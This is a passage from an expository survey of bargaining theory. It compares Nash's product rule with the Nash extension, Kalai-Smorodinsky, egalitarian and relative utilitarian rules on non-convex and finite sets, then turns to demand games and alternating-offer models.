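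The proof uses logarithms. Multiplying a gain by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so under scale invariance the same change in the logarithms counts as an improvement wherever it starts. The improvements and their opposites each fill half of the space of possible changes. A flat surface separates the two halves, and its direction gives the weights for the first round. Changes along the surface produce ties in that round, and repeating the argument within the surface gives the weights for the next round.

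Peters and Vermeulen had studied finite sets earlier, also allowing rules that pick several deals. In *WPO, COV and IIA bargaining solutions*, they showed that any rule satisfying weak Pareto optimality, scale invariance and IIA selects from the deals with the largest weighted product. Most earlier results on non-convex sets are special cases of this result. In the version published in 2012, they described the further selection among these deals as a series of weighted products, with a strange exception.

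On finite sets, a rule can break ties erratically. It might count doubling the first party's gain at the second's expense as an improvement, but multiplying it by 1.5 as a change for the worse. From (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), which all have a product of 36, it would then pick (6, 6). Extending this pattern consistently to every change requires the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians assume certain objects exist without constructing them. Peters and Vermeulen proved that no formula can define such a rule, so nobody could program one that covers every finite set.

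Ties also explain why rules that may pick several deals need a continuity condition if Nash's symmetry condition is dropped. Xu and Yoshihara (2011), in *Rationality and Solutions to Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, considered rules that follow one consistent ranking of all possible deals. They found that scale invariance does not force such a rule to pick every deal with the largest weighted product, because the rule might break ties. They therefore added a continuity condition, which requires that if one deal beats another, it still does after a small enough change to either. A rule that breaks ties in the first party's favour fails this condition, since (4, 1) beats (1, 4) but (3.99, 1) loses to (1, 4). Xu and Yoshihara say their finding contrasts sharply with Zhou's. By Peters and Vermeulen's theorem, however, rules that fail the continuity condition still select from the deals with the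 largest weighted product, so the contrast concerns only ties.

### Sets on which ties cannot occur

Some sets are not convex but still have only one best deal. To identify them, Qin, Shi and Tan (2015), in *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems*, took logarithms of the gains, which turns the product into a sum:

ln(x₁x₂) = ln x₁ + ln x₂.

Let V be the set of all pairs (v₁, v₂) such that some feasible deal with positive gains x₁ and x₂ has v₁ ≤ ln x₁ and v₂ ≤ ln x₂. Qin and colleagues call the bargaining problem *log-convex* if, for any two different Pareto optimal points of V, all the points between them lie in the interior of V. So the upper right edge of V must curve outwards, without dents or sloping straight stretches.

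The midpoint of two logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, the square root of the product. So if two deals x and y are Pareto optimal, log-convexity requires some feasible deal to give the parties more than √(x₁y₁) and √(x₂y₂) respectively. Convexity is harder to satisfy because it requires the ordinary averages to be feasible, and the average of two different positive numbers is larger than their geometric mean. So every convex set with free disposal is log-convex if it is closed and bounded and some deal benefits both parties.

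The set of possible gains for the nightclub and the yoga studio is log-convex but not convex. At volumes of 0.1 and 0.6, the club's and studio's gains are (10, 81) and (60, 16). Their averages are 35 and 48.5, but when the club gains 35, the studio can gain only about 42. Their geometric means are about 24.5 and 36, and when the club gains 24.5, the studio can gain 57.

For sets with a smooth edge, Qin and colleagues give a simpler test, based on the percentage of its gain that one party loses when the other's gain rises by 1 per cent. The problem is log-convex if this percentage rises steadily along the edge. For the club and the studio it is 2v/(1 − v), which rises with the volume v. With equal weights, the Nash solution is at v = 1/3, where the percentage equals 1. Other weights require other values, and each value occurs at only one volume.

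Qin and colleagues proved that a log-convex problem has only one deal with the largest weighted product, whatever positive weights are chosen. Individual rationality, scale invariance and IIA therefore fully determine a single-valued rule once the weights are known. Qin and colleagues also proved that the log-convex problems are the widest class for which this holds, among problems with closed sets, free disposal, an upper bound on gains and some deal that benefits both parties. Adding any other such problem creates a tie for some choice of weights, and two rules could break that tie differently.

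The words "for some choice of weights" matter because a problem that is not log-convex can still have a unique solution under equal weights. With free disposal, the deals (1, 1000) and (30, 30) do not form a log-convex problem, but only the first has the largest product under equal weights. They tie if the first party's weight is about 0.508. Someone who is certain that the weights should be equal can therefore use the product on many more sets than this theorem suggests. But if bargaining power is estimated from data, a slightly different estimate could lead to a very different deal.

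Two firms with different costs provide a more practical example. In one that Qin and colleagues give, customers buy 20 − p units at price p, and each unit costs firm A nothing and firm B 10. The firms can agree on a price and on how much each will sell, but cannot pay each other. If B earns π₂, A can earn at most

π₁ = 100 − π₂ − 3(5π₂)^(2/3).

A alone could earn 100 and B alone could earn 25. If B earns half of its maximum, A can earn only about 40, so the set is not convex. But it is log-convex, and the product of their profits has a single maximum at a price of about 13.90. A then earns about 42.4 and B about 11.9. They sell equal quantities because, at any fixed price, an equal split of sales maximizes the product of their profits.

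Qin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on demand, such problems are log-convex whenever A's profit as a monopolist is a strictly concave function of the price and B's cost is below A's monopoly price. They proved a similar result for wage bargaining between a firm's shareholders and employees. If demand is a straight line, profit falls with the wage in the same way as the studio's gain falls with the volume. Nash's theory, with weights if necessary, therefore applies without lotteries to these standard economic examples.

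Log-convexity does not help the heirs with a house and a piano. A finite set with two or more Pareto optimal deals that benefit both parties is never log-convex, even with free disposal, because the set has no deals between those. For some choice of weights, two of those deals will tie.

### Treating near ties as ties

Nobody can measure utilities exactly, so a rule could treat deals as tied if their products are close enough. In *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Nakada and Nakamura describe rules of this kind. For example, a rule might reject a deal only if another is better for everyone or has a product more than 1 per cent higher. This rule would pick both selfish offers in the Nice-or-Die domain even if B's favourite were worth 1,001 to B. A program could still make its favourite the only choice by overstating its value, but it would have to overstate it by more than 10 units instead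 of one.

Such a rule violates the version of IIA for sets of deals. Suppose deals *a* and *b* have products of 100 and 100.9, and neither is better for everyone. The rule picks both. If a deal *c* with a product of 101.5 becomes available, the rule rejects *a* but keeps *b*, which is within 1 per cent of *c*. IIA would require it to keep both or neither.

Nakada and Nakamura split IIA into two parts. They keep the first, which requires that a picked deal is still picked from any smaller set that contains it. They reject the second, which requires that deals picked together from a small set are either all picked or all rejected when more deals become available. In its place they use two weaker conditions. A deal picked from each of two sets must also be picked from the two sets combined. And if new deals become available but the rule picks none of them, it must keep all the deals it picked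 before. (Nakamura has also weakened IIA in another way, by applying it only when each party's best gain stays the same.)

Together with scale invariance, continuity and a form of weak Pareto optimality, these conditions lead to what Nakada and Nakamura call *coarse Nash solutions*. Each solution has a list of changes that count as improvements, where a change is measured by the differences in the logarithms of the gains. The list must include every change that benefits everyone and exclude every change that benefits nobody. If two changes are on the list, their sum must be too. The solution picks every deal from which no improvement is possible.

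With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the list depends on the ratio of the products. Nakada and Nakamura state the threshold in their example as a difference between products, but their definition implies a ratio. A fixed difference would also break scale invariance, because doubling one party's utilities doubles every difference.

For each coarse Nash solution, there is a weighted Nash solution whose deals it always includes, though it may pick others too. If the rule also treats the parties alike, it includes every deal with the largest unweighted product. The narrowest of these rules are the weighted Nash solutions themselves, and the broadest picks every weakly Pareto optimal deal.

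A rule with a tolerance can accept wasteful deals. With a tolerance of 25 per cent, it would accept the version of Bill and Jack's barter in which Bill gives up the box instead of the ball. That deal is weakly Pareto optimal, and its product of 50 is within 25 per cent of the maximum, 60.

An arbitrator who is unsure about bargaining power can instead reject a deal only if some other deal has a larger weighted product for every plausible set of weights. If the arbitrator thinks Bill's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, only (12, 5) and (14, 4) survive of the seven Pareto optimal pairs of gains in Nash's barter. These two deals differ only in who gets the ball. Nash's deal, (12, 5), has the larger weighted product if Bill's weight is below about 0.59, and (14, 4) does if it is higher. The arbitrator rejects the version with the box because Nash's deal has a larger weighted product for every weight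 in the range.

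## Third answer: use a different rule

No tie-breaking rule can select the nice offer in the Nice-or-Die domain, because its Nash product is below the maximum. Baarslag notes in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* that neither program has an advantage in the domain. An arbitrator who wants a single answer that favours neither program must pick the nice offer, which means giving up one of Nash's four conditions.

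Conley and Wilkie's rule, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and the egalitarian rule all pick the nice offer. Each takes the last feasible point on a straight line from the disagreement point, and they differ only in the line's direction. Relative utilitarianism instead rescales each party's gains and picks the deal with the largest sum.

### A line towards the best lottery

Conley and Wilkie reject lotteries as agreements but still use them to choose the direction of the line. They argue that lotteries are among the opportunities of anyone who values them at the average of their prizes, and that a rule should respond to all opportunities, even those that nobody may sign. Their rule, the *Nash extension*, first finds the Nash solution of the convex hull, which they call the *ethical point*. It then follows the line from disagreement towards the ethical point and picks the last feasible point on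 the way:

NE(S, d) = the largest point of S on the segment from d to N(conv S, d),

where N is Nash's rule for convex sets. If S is already convex, the ethical point is feasible and the rule gives the same answer as Nash's.

In the Nice-or-Die domain, the ethical point is (580, 580), the average result of a fair coin toss between the selfish offers. The line towards it runs along the diagonal, and the last feasible point on it is (299, 299), the nice offer.

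With free disposal, the Nash extension always gives one answer, which changes continuously with the set of deals. The ethical point moves continuously because it is the Nash solution of a convex set. The line cannot suddenly become much shorter either, because any point worse for both parties than the old answer stays feasible after a small enough change in the set. If B's favourite offer were worth 1,001 to B instead of 1,000, the ethical point would move by less than one unit and the Nash extension would pick about (298.6, 299), whereas the product rule would switch to B's favourite.

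The drawback of this rule is that it can waste gains. In the barter without the pen, the best sure deals give Bill and Jack gains of (8, 1), (6, 3), (4, 5) and (2, 6), and the ethical point is (4.5, 4.5). The rule picks (4, 4), so Jack would have to throw away one of the five units he gains at (4, 5). Xu and Yoshihara give a more extreme example, with deals worth (1, 36), (2, 18) and (36, 1). The Nash extension picks (2, 2), although (2, 18) gives the second party nine times as much without giving the first any less. I find it hard to see how an arbitrator could defend that choice to the second party.

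Xu and Yoshihara's survey defines the rule slightly differently, using the hull of only the deals with the largest product. This makes no difference in their example, but it would make the rule discontinuous. In the Nice-or-Die domain, raising B's favourite to 1,001 would make it the only deal with the largest product, and the answer would jump from the nice offer to B's favourite.

The Nash extension keeps weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. Continuity and a new condition, *ethical monotonicity*, take the place of IIA. Suppose S shrinks to S′ while the disagreement point stays the same. If the hull of S′ still contains the ethical point of S, then nobody may benefit from the loss of the other deals:

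if S′ ⊆ S and f(conv S, d) is in conv S′, then fᵢ(S′, d) ≤ fᵢ(S, d) for every party i.

Conley and Wilkie proved that only the Nash extension meets all five conditions. For two parties, we can choose units that put the ethical point at (1, 1). Let (a, a) be the last feasible point on the line. If we ignore deals in which someone loses, the feasible set fits inside the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), as in Nash's proof. We then remove from the triangle every point that is better for both parties than (a, a). The remaining set still contains the feasible set and is symmetric, so symmetry and weak Pareto optimality make (a, a) its solution. They also make (1, 1) the solution of its hull, which is the whole triangle. The hull of the feasible set contains (1, 1), so by ethical monotonicity neither party can get more than a. If the edge of the feasible set slopes downwards everywhere,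 (a, a) is the only weakly Pareto optimal point within this limit. Continuity extends the proof to sets with flat or vertical edges.

Ethical monotonicity and Pareto optimality together imply IIA on convex sets but not on other sets, where the Nash extension violates IIA. If A's favourite offer disappears from the Nice-or-Die domain, the nice offer remains, but the ethical point becomes a lottery between the nice offer and B's favourite. The line then points towards about (179, 904), and the rule picks (160, 807).

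### Equal fractions of the best gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky aim the line at the *ideal point*, the list of the best gains that each party could get from any deal that harms nobody. Usually no single deal gives everyone their best gain. If disagreement is worth zero and party i's best gain is mᵢ, the rule picks

t × (m₁, …, mₙ), for the largest t that makes this point feasible.

Every party gets the same fraction t of its best gain. Each program in the Nice-or-Die domain could gain at most 1,000, so the line again runs along the diagonal. It stops at the nice offer, where each program gets 29.9 per cent of its best gain.

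The two economists objected that under Nash's rule a party can lose when more deals become available. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) calls this effect an idiosyncrasy of the Nash solution. The economists' example compares two convex sets that both have the disagreement point at (0, 0).

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Other corners | (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0.7), (1, 0) |
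| Nash solution | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.7) |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) |

The second set contains the first and offers party 2 more at every level of party 1's utility above zero. For example, when party 1 gets 0.75, party 2 can get 0.775 instead of 0.75. But Nash's rule lowers party 2's utility from 0.75 to 0.7, because party 1's gain rises by a third while party 2's falls by about 7 per cent, so the product goes up. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives both parties slightly more in the second set than in the first.

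They replaced IIA with *monotonicity*. In a two-party bargain, if new deals become available but one party's best gain stays the same, the other party must not end up worse off.

Conley and Wilkie showed that the argument for this rule does not need convexity. With free disposal, a weaker form of monotonicity is enough: neither party may lose when the set grows but both best gains stay the same. Choose units that make both best gains 1, and suppose the line stops at (t, t). The feasible set then contains a smaller set, made up of (1, 0), (0, 1), (t, t) and everything below them. The feasible set has nothing better for both parties than (t, t), so it lies inside a larger set with corners at (1, t) and (t, 1). The smaller and larger sets are both symmetric with best gains of 1, so symmetry and weak Pareto optimality select (t, t) from each. By monotonicity, each party gets at least t from the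 feasible set because it contains the smaller set, and at most t because it lies inside the larger one.

The rule violates IIA because removing a deal can lower someone's best gain. Suppose two people divide $100 and each values money in proportion to the amount. The rule gives them $50 each. If a new law prevents the first person from receiving more than $50, the equal split is still available. But the first person's best gain is now $50 and the second's is still $100, so the rule gives them about $33 and $67.

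### Equal gains

The *egalitarian rule* gives every party the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible:

E(S, d) = the largest x in S with x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂ = … = xₙ − dₙ.

Kalai gave the first set of conditions for the egalitarian rule in 1977. His version of monotonicity is stronger than the one he had used with Smorodinsky. It requires that nobody lose when new deals become available, whatever happens to the best gains. Xu and Yoshihara derived the rule from weak Pareto optimality, IIA and the requirement that the parties gain equally in symmetric sets. These are three of Nash's four conditions, so the egalitarian rule lacks only scale invariance.

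That is a lot to give up if the units are arbitrary. The egalitarian rule picks the nice offer in the Nice-or-Die domain. Doubling all of A's utilities leaves A's preferences unchanged but makes the offers worth (320, 1,000), (598, 299) and (2,000, 160). The diagonal then stops at (320, 320), below B's favourite, and A's gain in the original units falls from 299 to 160. The egalitarian rule therefore suits parties whose gains have a common unit, such as money. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule avoids this problem because doubling a party's utilities also doubles that party's best gain.

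### Lines that end where there is no deal

Suppose the nice offer were not available. The Nash extension, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and the egalitarian rule would all select (160, 160), on the diagonal, but no offer gives the programs these gains. They could reach them only if the winner of a selfish offer destroyed 840 units of its own utility. Conley and Wilkie consider free disposal a mild assumption. It may be mild when parties can burn money or leave goods unused, but it is not when they must choose from a list of fixed contracts.

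Conley and Wilkie also suggest studying parties who can agree part of the time and disagree the rest. This would not help the two programs, because it would add the straight lines from the disagreement point to each selfish offer, and the diagonal meets these lines only at the disagreement point.

With three or more parties, the problem can arise even when lotteries are available. Suppose Ann and Ben both want a job with Cal. Whoever gets it gains 1, and so does Cal, so the possible gains for Ann, Ben and Cal are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each party's best gain is 1, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule requires all three to gain equally. But even with lotteries, Cal's gain is always the sum of Ann's and Ben's, so the gains are equal only if nobody gains anything. A coin toss between Ann and Ben would give expected gains of (½, ½, 1), which is better for everyone. With free disposal, the rule would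 pick (½, ½, ½), and Cal would have to throw away half a unit.

Nagahisa and Tanaka (2002), in *Kalai-Smorodinsky解の公理化*, the Japanese version of their *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, adapted the rule to finite sets. Instead of following a line, they work out the fraction of its best gain that each party gets from each deal. The rule picks every deal for which the smallest of these fractions is as large as possible:

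maximise min(x₁/m₁, …, xₙ/mₙ) over the deals x in S.

On a two-party convex set with free disposal, this gives the same answer as the original rule. In the Nice-or-Die domain, the smallest fraction is 0.299 for the nice offer and 0.16 for each selfish offer, so the rule selects the nice offer. Without the nice offer, the selfish offers would tie, and the programs would need a tie-breaker, as they do under the product rule.

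In the barter without the pen, Bill's best gain from a sure deal that harms neither man is 8, and Jack's is 6. The line towards (8, 6) stops at (4, 3), which is not one of the deals. The finite version picks both (6, 3) and (4, 5), since in each deal the smaller of the two men's fractions of their best gains is one half. Each is better than (4, 3) for one man and no worse for the other.

The adapted rule violates the original monotonicity condition, the property for which Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted the rule. In Nagahisa and Tanaka's example, the parties can disagree or choose a deal worth (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 2). The rule picks (1, 2), where the smallest fraction is one third. If a deal worth (1.5, 1.5) is added, the rule picks that instead. Each party's best possible gain is still 3, but the second party's gain falls from 2 to 1.5, which the condition forbids.

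Nagahisa and Tanaka therefore used a different condition, which concerns each party's minimum, the least it could get from any of the picked deals. If new deals become available without changing any party's best gain, and some deal now gives every party more than its old minimum, then every party's minimum must go up. The example satisfies this condition because no deal gives the first party more than 1 and also gives the second more than 2. They proved that their rule is the only one that meets this condition, scale invariance, anonymity, a form of continuity, and a version of IIA that applies only when the best gains stay the same.

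These five conditions conflict with full Pareto optimality. Suppose the Nice-or-Die domain also had an offer worth 299 to A and 400 to B. Its smallest fraction would be 0.299, the same as for the nice offer, so the rule would pick both, although the new offer is better for B and no worse for A. The rule could be changed to break such ties by comparing the next smallest fractions. Haruo Imai proposed a rule of this kind in 1983, and Nagahisa and Tanaka note that it is Pareto optimal but not continuous.

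*Nonconvex n-person bargaining* (2003) develops another family of Pareto optimal rules based on Kalai and Smorodinsky's. These *efficient maxmin solutions* can also give several answers to one problem, but such problems are rare when the feasible set consists of smooth pieces. This helps firms negotiating over prices and quantities, but not heirs with a house and a piano, who have only separate points to choose from.

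### Adding up rescaled gains

*Relative utilitarianism* uses the same fractions but adds them up instead of looking for the smallest:

maximise x₁/m₁ + … + xₙ/mₙ over the deals x in S.

In the Nice-or-Die domain, each selfish offer has a sum of 0.16 + 1 = 1.16, and the nice offer has a sum of 0.598. Relative utilitarianism therefore picks both selfish offers, as the product rule does. In the barter without the pen, it picks (4, 5), which has a sum of 4/8 + 5/6, or about 1.33.

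*Rational Bargaining* supports this rule because it never makes a coin toss better than both of its results. For any lottery, the sum of the parties' average fractions is the average of the sums for the deals in it, so it can't be larger than the sum for the best of those deals. Mixing deals doesn't raise anyone's best gain either, so the scales stay the same. Allowing lotteries therefore doesn't change which sure deals are best. The rule may also pick lotteries among those deals, but only as equally good. In the Nice-or-Die domain, for example, it would accept either selfish offer or a coin toss between them.

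This depends on first leaving out deals in which someone loses and then adding lotteries, as Peitler does. Otherwise lotteries can change the scales. In Nash's example with nine goods, a lottery in which Bill might lose raises Jack's best gain from 8 to 8.5, though the rule picks Nash's deal either way.

Peitler proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets six conditions. The first three, scale invariance, anonymity and full Pareto optimality, are familiar from the product rule. The fourth is the version of IIA that applies only when the best gains stay the same. The fifth is no benefit of randomisation. The sixth, *convexity*, requires that if a rule picks two points from a convex set, it also picks every point between them. Nash's rule meets all of these except no benefit of randomisation.

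The proof for two parties resembles Nash's but uses a different imaginary bargain in place of his square. After rescaling, each party's best gain is 1. Suppose the set contains only disagreement and the deals (1, x), (x, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where x lies between 0 and 1. By Pareto optimality and anonymity, the rule picks both (1, x) and (x, 1). If lotteries are then allowed, the no-benefit-of-randomisation axiom requires the rule to keep both deals, and convexity requires it to pick the whole segment between them, where the two gains add up to 1 + x. Pareto optimality rules out everything else.

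Any feasible set with best gains of 1 fits inside a hull of this kind, with 1 + x equal to the set's largest sum of gains. The set's deals with that sum lie on the segment, so by the restricted version of IIA, the rule chooses them. Scale invariance extends the result to all other units.

Full IIA would contradict the other conditions. In the barter without the pen, the rule picks only (4, 5). If (8, 1) becomes unavailable, Bill's best gain drops from 8 to 6, so the deals worth (6, 3) and (4, 5) both have a sum of 1.5 and the rule picks both.

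Relative utilitarianism can also leave someone with nothing. For the nightclub and the yoga studio, the sum of the fractions is v + (1 − v)², where v is the volume. The sum equals 1 at silence and at full volume and is smaller at every volume in between. The two extremes therefore tie for best under this rule, and each gives one neighbour nothing. When two people divide a dollar and each values money in proportion to the amount, every division of the whole dollar has the same sum, including one that gives it all to one person.

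A small change in the available deals can turn this indifference into a one-sided answer. In an example from *Rational Bargaining*, an arbitrator can divide a dollar between two people or invest it in a project. The project pays the second person one dollar for certain and the first person one dollar with probability λ. If λ is 1 per cent, the project's utilities sum to 1.01, so relative utilitarianism chooses it over every division of the dollar. Nash's rule, with lotteries, would give each person about 50 cents on average. So even on convex sets, where Nash's rule is continuous, a small change in the deals can abruptly change relative utilitarianism's answer. An arbitrator who accepts Peitler's argument about coin tosses must also accept these results.

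### The rules side by side

The next table compares the rules' results, assuming free disposal for those that follow a line. At a volume of 0.38, the club and the studio each gain about 38.

| Rule | Nice-or-Die | Only the two selfish offers | Barter without the pen | Club and studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | Both selfish offers | Both | (4, 5) | Volume 0.33 |
| Nash extension | Nice offer | (160, 160) | (4, 4) | Volume 0.38 |
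| Kalai and Smorodinsky | Nice offer | (160, 160) | (4, 3) | Volume 0.38 |
| Nagahisa and Tanaka | Nice offer | Both | (6, 3) and (4, 5) | Volume 0.38 |
| Egalitarian | Nice offer | (160, 160) | (4, 4) | Volume 0.38 |
| Relative utilitarian | Both selfish offers | Both | (4, 5) | Silence or full volume |

The table below describes each rule on non-convex sets where some deal benefits everyone. For rules that can pick several deals, "continuous" has Kaneko's weaker meaning. All the rules that are both single-valued and continuous are only weakly Pareto optimal, as Ok and Zhou's theorem implies. They also need free disposal, so they do not work on every finite set.

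| Rule | Single-valued | Continuous | Pareto optimal | IIA | Scale invariant | Works on finite sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product, all ties kept | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product, ties always broken for the same party (two parties) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash extension | Yes | Yes | Weakly | No | Yes | No |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Only if best gains stay the same | Yes | No |
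| Nagahisa and Tanaka | No | Yes | Weakly | Only if best gains stay the same | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes | No | No |
| Relative utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes | Only if best gains stay the same | Yes | Yes |

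## Fourth answer: derive the deal from the bargaining process

Another way to justify a bargaining rule is to model how the parties bargain and work out which deal rational parties would reach. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950, published in *Econometrica* in 1953), Nash derived his solution twice, once from conditions on the outcome and once from a model of the negotiation. Serrano's *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (2004) describes the research that followed as an attempt to connect cooperative game theory, which assumes binding agreements, with non-cooperative game theory, which models each player's moves.

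This approach is better suited to predicting deals than to recommending them. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein write in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989) that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what is just or what a reasonable arbiter would do. They look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither party could do better by changing only its own strategy. If there is only one equilibrium, it gives a definite answer even where the conditions on rules conflict.

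### Demands made at the same time

In Nash's *demand game*, both parties name the utility they want at the same time. If the two demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get their disagreement utilities, which we again set to zero.

When two people divide $100, this game has far too many equilibria. If one person demands $70, the other's best response is to demand $30, and the same holds for every other split. In another equilibrium, both demand the full $100 and get nothing.

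Nash removed most of these equilibria by making the parties slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Suppose they know only that the sum is within a dollar or so of $100. A higher demand is then worth more if it succeeds but is less likely to succeed. At a split of $70 and $30, an extra dollar would raise the smaller demand by 3.3 per cent and the larger by only 1.4 per cent, but would reduce the chance of a deal by the same amount. The person asking for $30 therefore has more reason to raise their demand, and only when the demands are equal does neither person have a reason to change.

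For other feasible sets, let p(u₁, u₂) be the probability that the demands are compatible. Each party chooses its demand to maximise uᵢ × p, so in an equilibrium with a chance of agreement

uᵢ × ∂p/∂uᵢ = −p for both parties.

At equilibrium, raising either demand by a small percentage lowers the probability of a deal by the same percentage. If one demand rises by 1 per cent and the other falls by 1 per cent, the probability stays roughly the same, and so does the product of the demands. The product therefore has zero slope at the equilibrium along a curve of equal probability. If the feasible set is convex and Nash's assumptions about p hold, the only such point on the curve is where the product is highest. As the uncertainty shrinks, the curve approaches the edge of the feasible set and the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

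Part of this argument works without convexity. Demands that maximise u₁ × u₂ × p are always an equilibrium, because neither party could then raise its own uᵢ × p, but there may be other equilibria. The nightclub and the yoga studio have no others, since the product of their gains is flat at only one volume, 1/3. In the Nice-or-Die domain with free disposal, all three offers remain equilibrium outcomes. If B demands just under 299, A cannot get much more than 299 either, because the only offer that is better for A leaves B with 160. Similar reasoning applies to each selfish offer, however small the uncertainty.

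*Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi, 2026) uses a related limit, in which players' penalties for infeasible choices grow ever larger, but it also assumes convex sets of choices.

Nash's 1953 paper also dropped his earlier assumption that neither party can hurt the other. Before making demands, each party commits to a threat. For example, Jack could threaten to break Bill's bat. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and every equilibrium leads to the same agreement. That result relies on lotteries to make the feasible set convex.

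### Taking turns to make offers

In the demand game, each party makes a single demand and is bound by it. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the parties take turns making offers for as long as they like, and both prefer to reach a given deal sooner rather than later. Rubinstein considered only *subgame perfect* equilibria, in which every threat is credible, meaning that the party making it would want to carry it out if the occasion arose.

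Suppose two people divide a dollar, and a dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars now, where δ is less than 1. Let M be the most and m the least that the person making the current offer can get in any such equilibrium. The other person could get at most M by refusing and making the next offer, which is worth δM now, so she accepts any offer above δM. The proposer therefore gets at least 1 − δM. By refusing, the other person could also get at least m in the next round, so the proposer gets at most 1 − δm:

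m ≥ 1 − δM and M ≤ 1 − δm.

Subtracting the first from the second gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal. Both must then be 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the first proposer offers about 47 cents, keeps 53, and the other accepts at once. The advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein credit this proof to Shaked and Sutton.

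Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this model to Nash's rule. In one of their versions, the parties don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a probability p that the talks collapse. Suppose party 1 always proposes (u₁, u₂) and party 2 always proposes (v₁, v₂). Each offers the other just enough to prevent a refusal:

u₂ = (1 − p)v₂ and v₁ = (1 − p)u₁.

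It follows that u₁u₂ = (1 − p)u₁v₂ = v₁v₂, so the two proposals have the same Nash product. Along the edge of a convex set, the product rises to a single peak and then falls, so the proposals lie on opposite sides of the peak. As p approaches zero, both proposals converge to the Nash solution.

If the parties differ in patience, the limit is a weighted Nash solution, with weights determined by the bargaining process. A party who discounts the future at twice the other's rate gets a third of the dollar.

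The process also helps to identify the disagreement point. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky conclude that the utilities and the disagreement point must fit whatever pushes the parties to settle. If they settle because talks might break down, the disagreement point is what each would get after a breakdown. If they settle to end a strike, it is what each gets while the strike lasts. An alternative that one party could take up at any time should not be used as the disagreement point. If one of two people dividing a dollar could leave with 30 cents, very patient bargainers would still split the dollar equally, because she would not want to carry out a threat to leave. Using 30 cents as her disagreement utility would wrongly give her 65 cents. If she could get 60 cents elsewhere, she would get 60 cents from the bargain.

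But the choice of process can also determine which solution results. In 1984 Hervé Moulin designed a game whose outcome is Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. The parties bid probabilities for the right to make the first proposal. If the other party rejects the winner's proposal, he can propose his own favourite deal, but even if the winner accepts, it takes effect only with the probability that the winner bid. The winner must therefore offer the other party at least that fraction of his best gain. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein question whether such an auction counts as bargaining in the usual sense. Their objection is reasonable, but it means that somebody has to judge which games resemble bargaining before using them to choose a solution.

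With three parties, alternating offers may not lead to a unique division, even when the set of deals is convex. In an example by Avner Shaked, three people take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and the other two must both agree. If a cake in the next round is worth at least half a cake now, every division is an equilibrium outcome. Anyone who proposes more for himself than the expected division gives him must leave somebody else with less than half. That person refuses because everyone now expects her to get the whole cake in the next round. *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* notes that convergence to the Nash solution typically requires a game with a unique equilibrium.

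### When the edge has a dent

The limit argument for two parties uses convexity to ensure that the product has only one peak. Suppose instead that the edge of the feasible set runs in straight lines from (0, 9) through (2, 8), (3, 3) and (8, 2) to (9, 0). The product then has two peaks of 16, at (2, 8) and (8, 2), and a trough of 9 between them, at (3, 3). If each refusal carries a 10 per cent chance of collapse, there are at least three equilibria in which each party always makes the same proposal.

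| Party 1 proposes | Party 2 proposes | Limit as the risk of collapse disappears |
|---|---|---|
| (2.15, 7.23) | (1.94, 8.03) | (2, 8) |
| (3.27, 2.95) | (2.95, 3.27) | (3, 3) |
| (8.03, 1.94) | (7.23, 2.15) | (8, 2) |

In each row, the party that receives an offer gets exactly 90 per cent of what it would get by refusing and making its own proposal. The two proposals have equal products, but two points with equal products can lie on either side of a local minimum of the product as well as a local maximum. So the parties may settle near (3, 3), where a small move in either direction would raise the product.

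Herrero (1989), in *The Nash Program*, studied this problem for non-convex sets, using equilibria in which the parties' strategies do not depend on past offers, as here. According to Serrano and Shimomura, in *Beyond Nash Bargaining Theory*, her solution includes all the critical points of the Nash product along the Pareto optimal edge, both local maxima and local minima. The deal with the highest Nash product is therefore still a possible result, but no longer the only one.

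Serrano and Shimomura found conditions that lead to the same set of points when the edge is smooth. For two parties, they require a rule that always picks something, picks only Pareto optimal points, is scale invariant, and divides a sum equally when the parties can transfer utility one for one. They replace IIA with *local independence*, which says that if a rule picks a point from one set, it must also pick it from any other set that has the same disagreement point and whose edge passes through the chosen point with the same slope. Their proof therefore needs only the line tangent to the edge at the chosen point, so a dent in the edge is not the obstacle that it is for Nash's square.

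Someone predicting the deal could use other facts, such as custom, to choose among these critical points. The points help an arbitrator less, because deals as different as (2, 8), (3, 3) and (8, 2) all pass the same local test.

Herings and Predtetchinski proved in *Bargaining with non-convexities* that, with free disposal and mild conditions on the set of deals, bargaining between any number of parties has an equilibrium in which they agree without lotteries or delay, even if the set is not convex. They also proved that when strategies do not depend on past offers, parties in equilibrium never randomise before reaching agreement. The working-paper version adds that randomising could sometimes benefit everyone. On the dented edge, a coin toss between (2, 8) and (8, 2) is worth 5 to each party, but the parties may settle near (3, 3).

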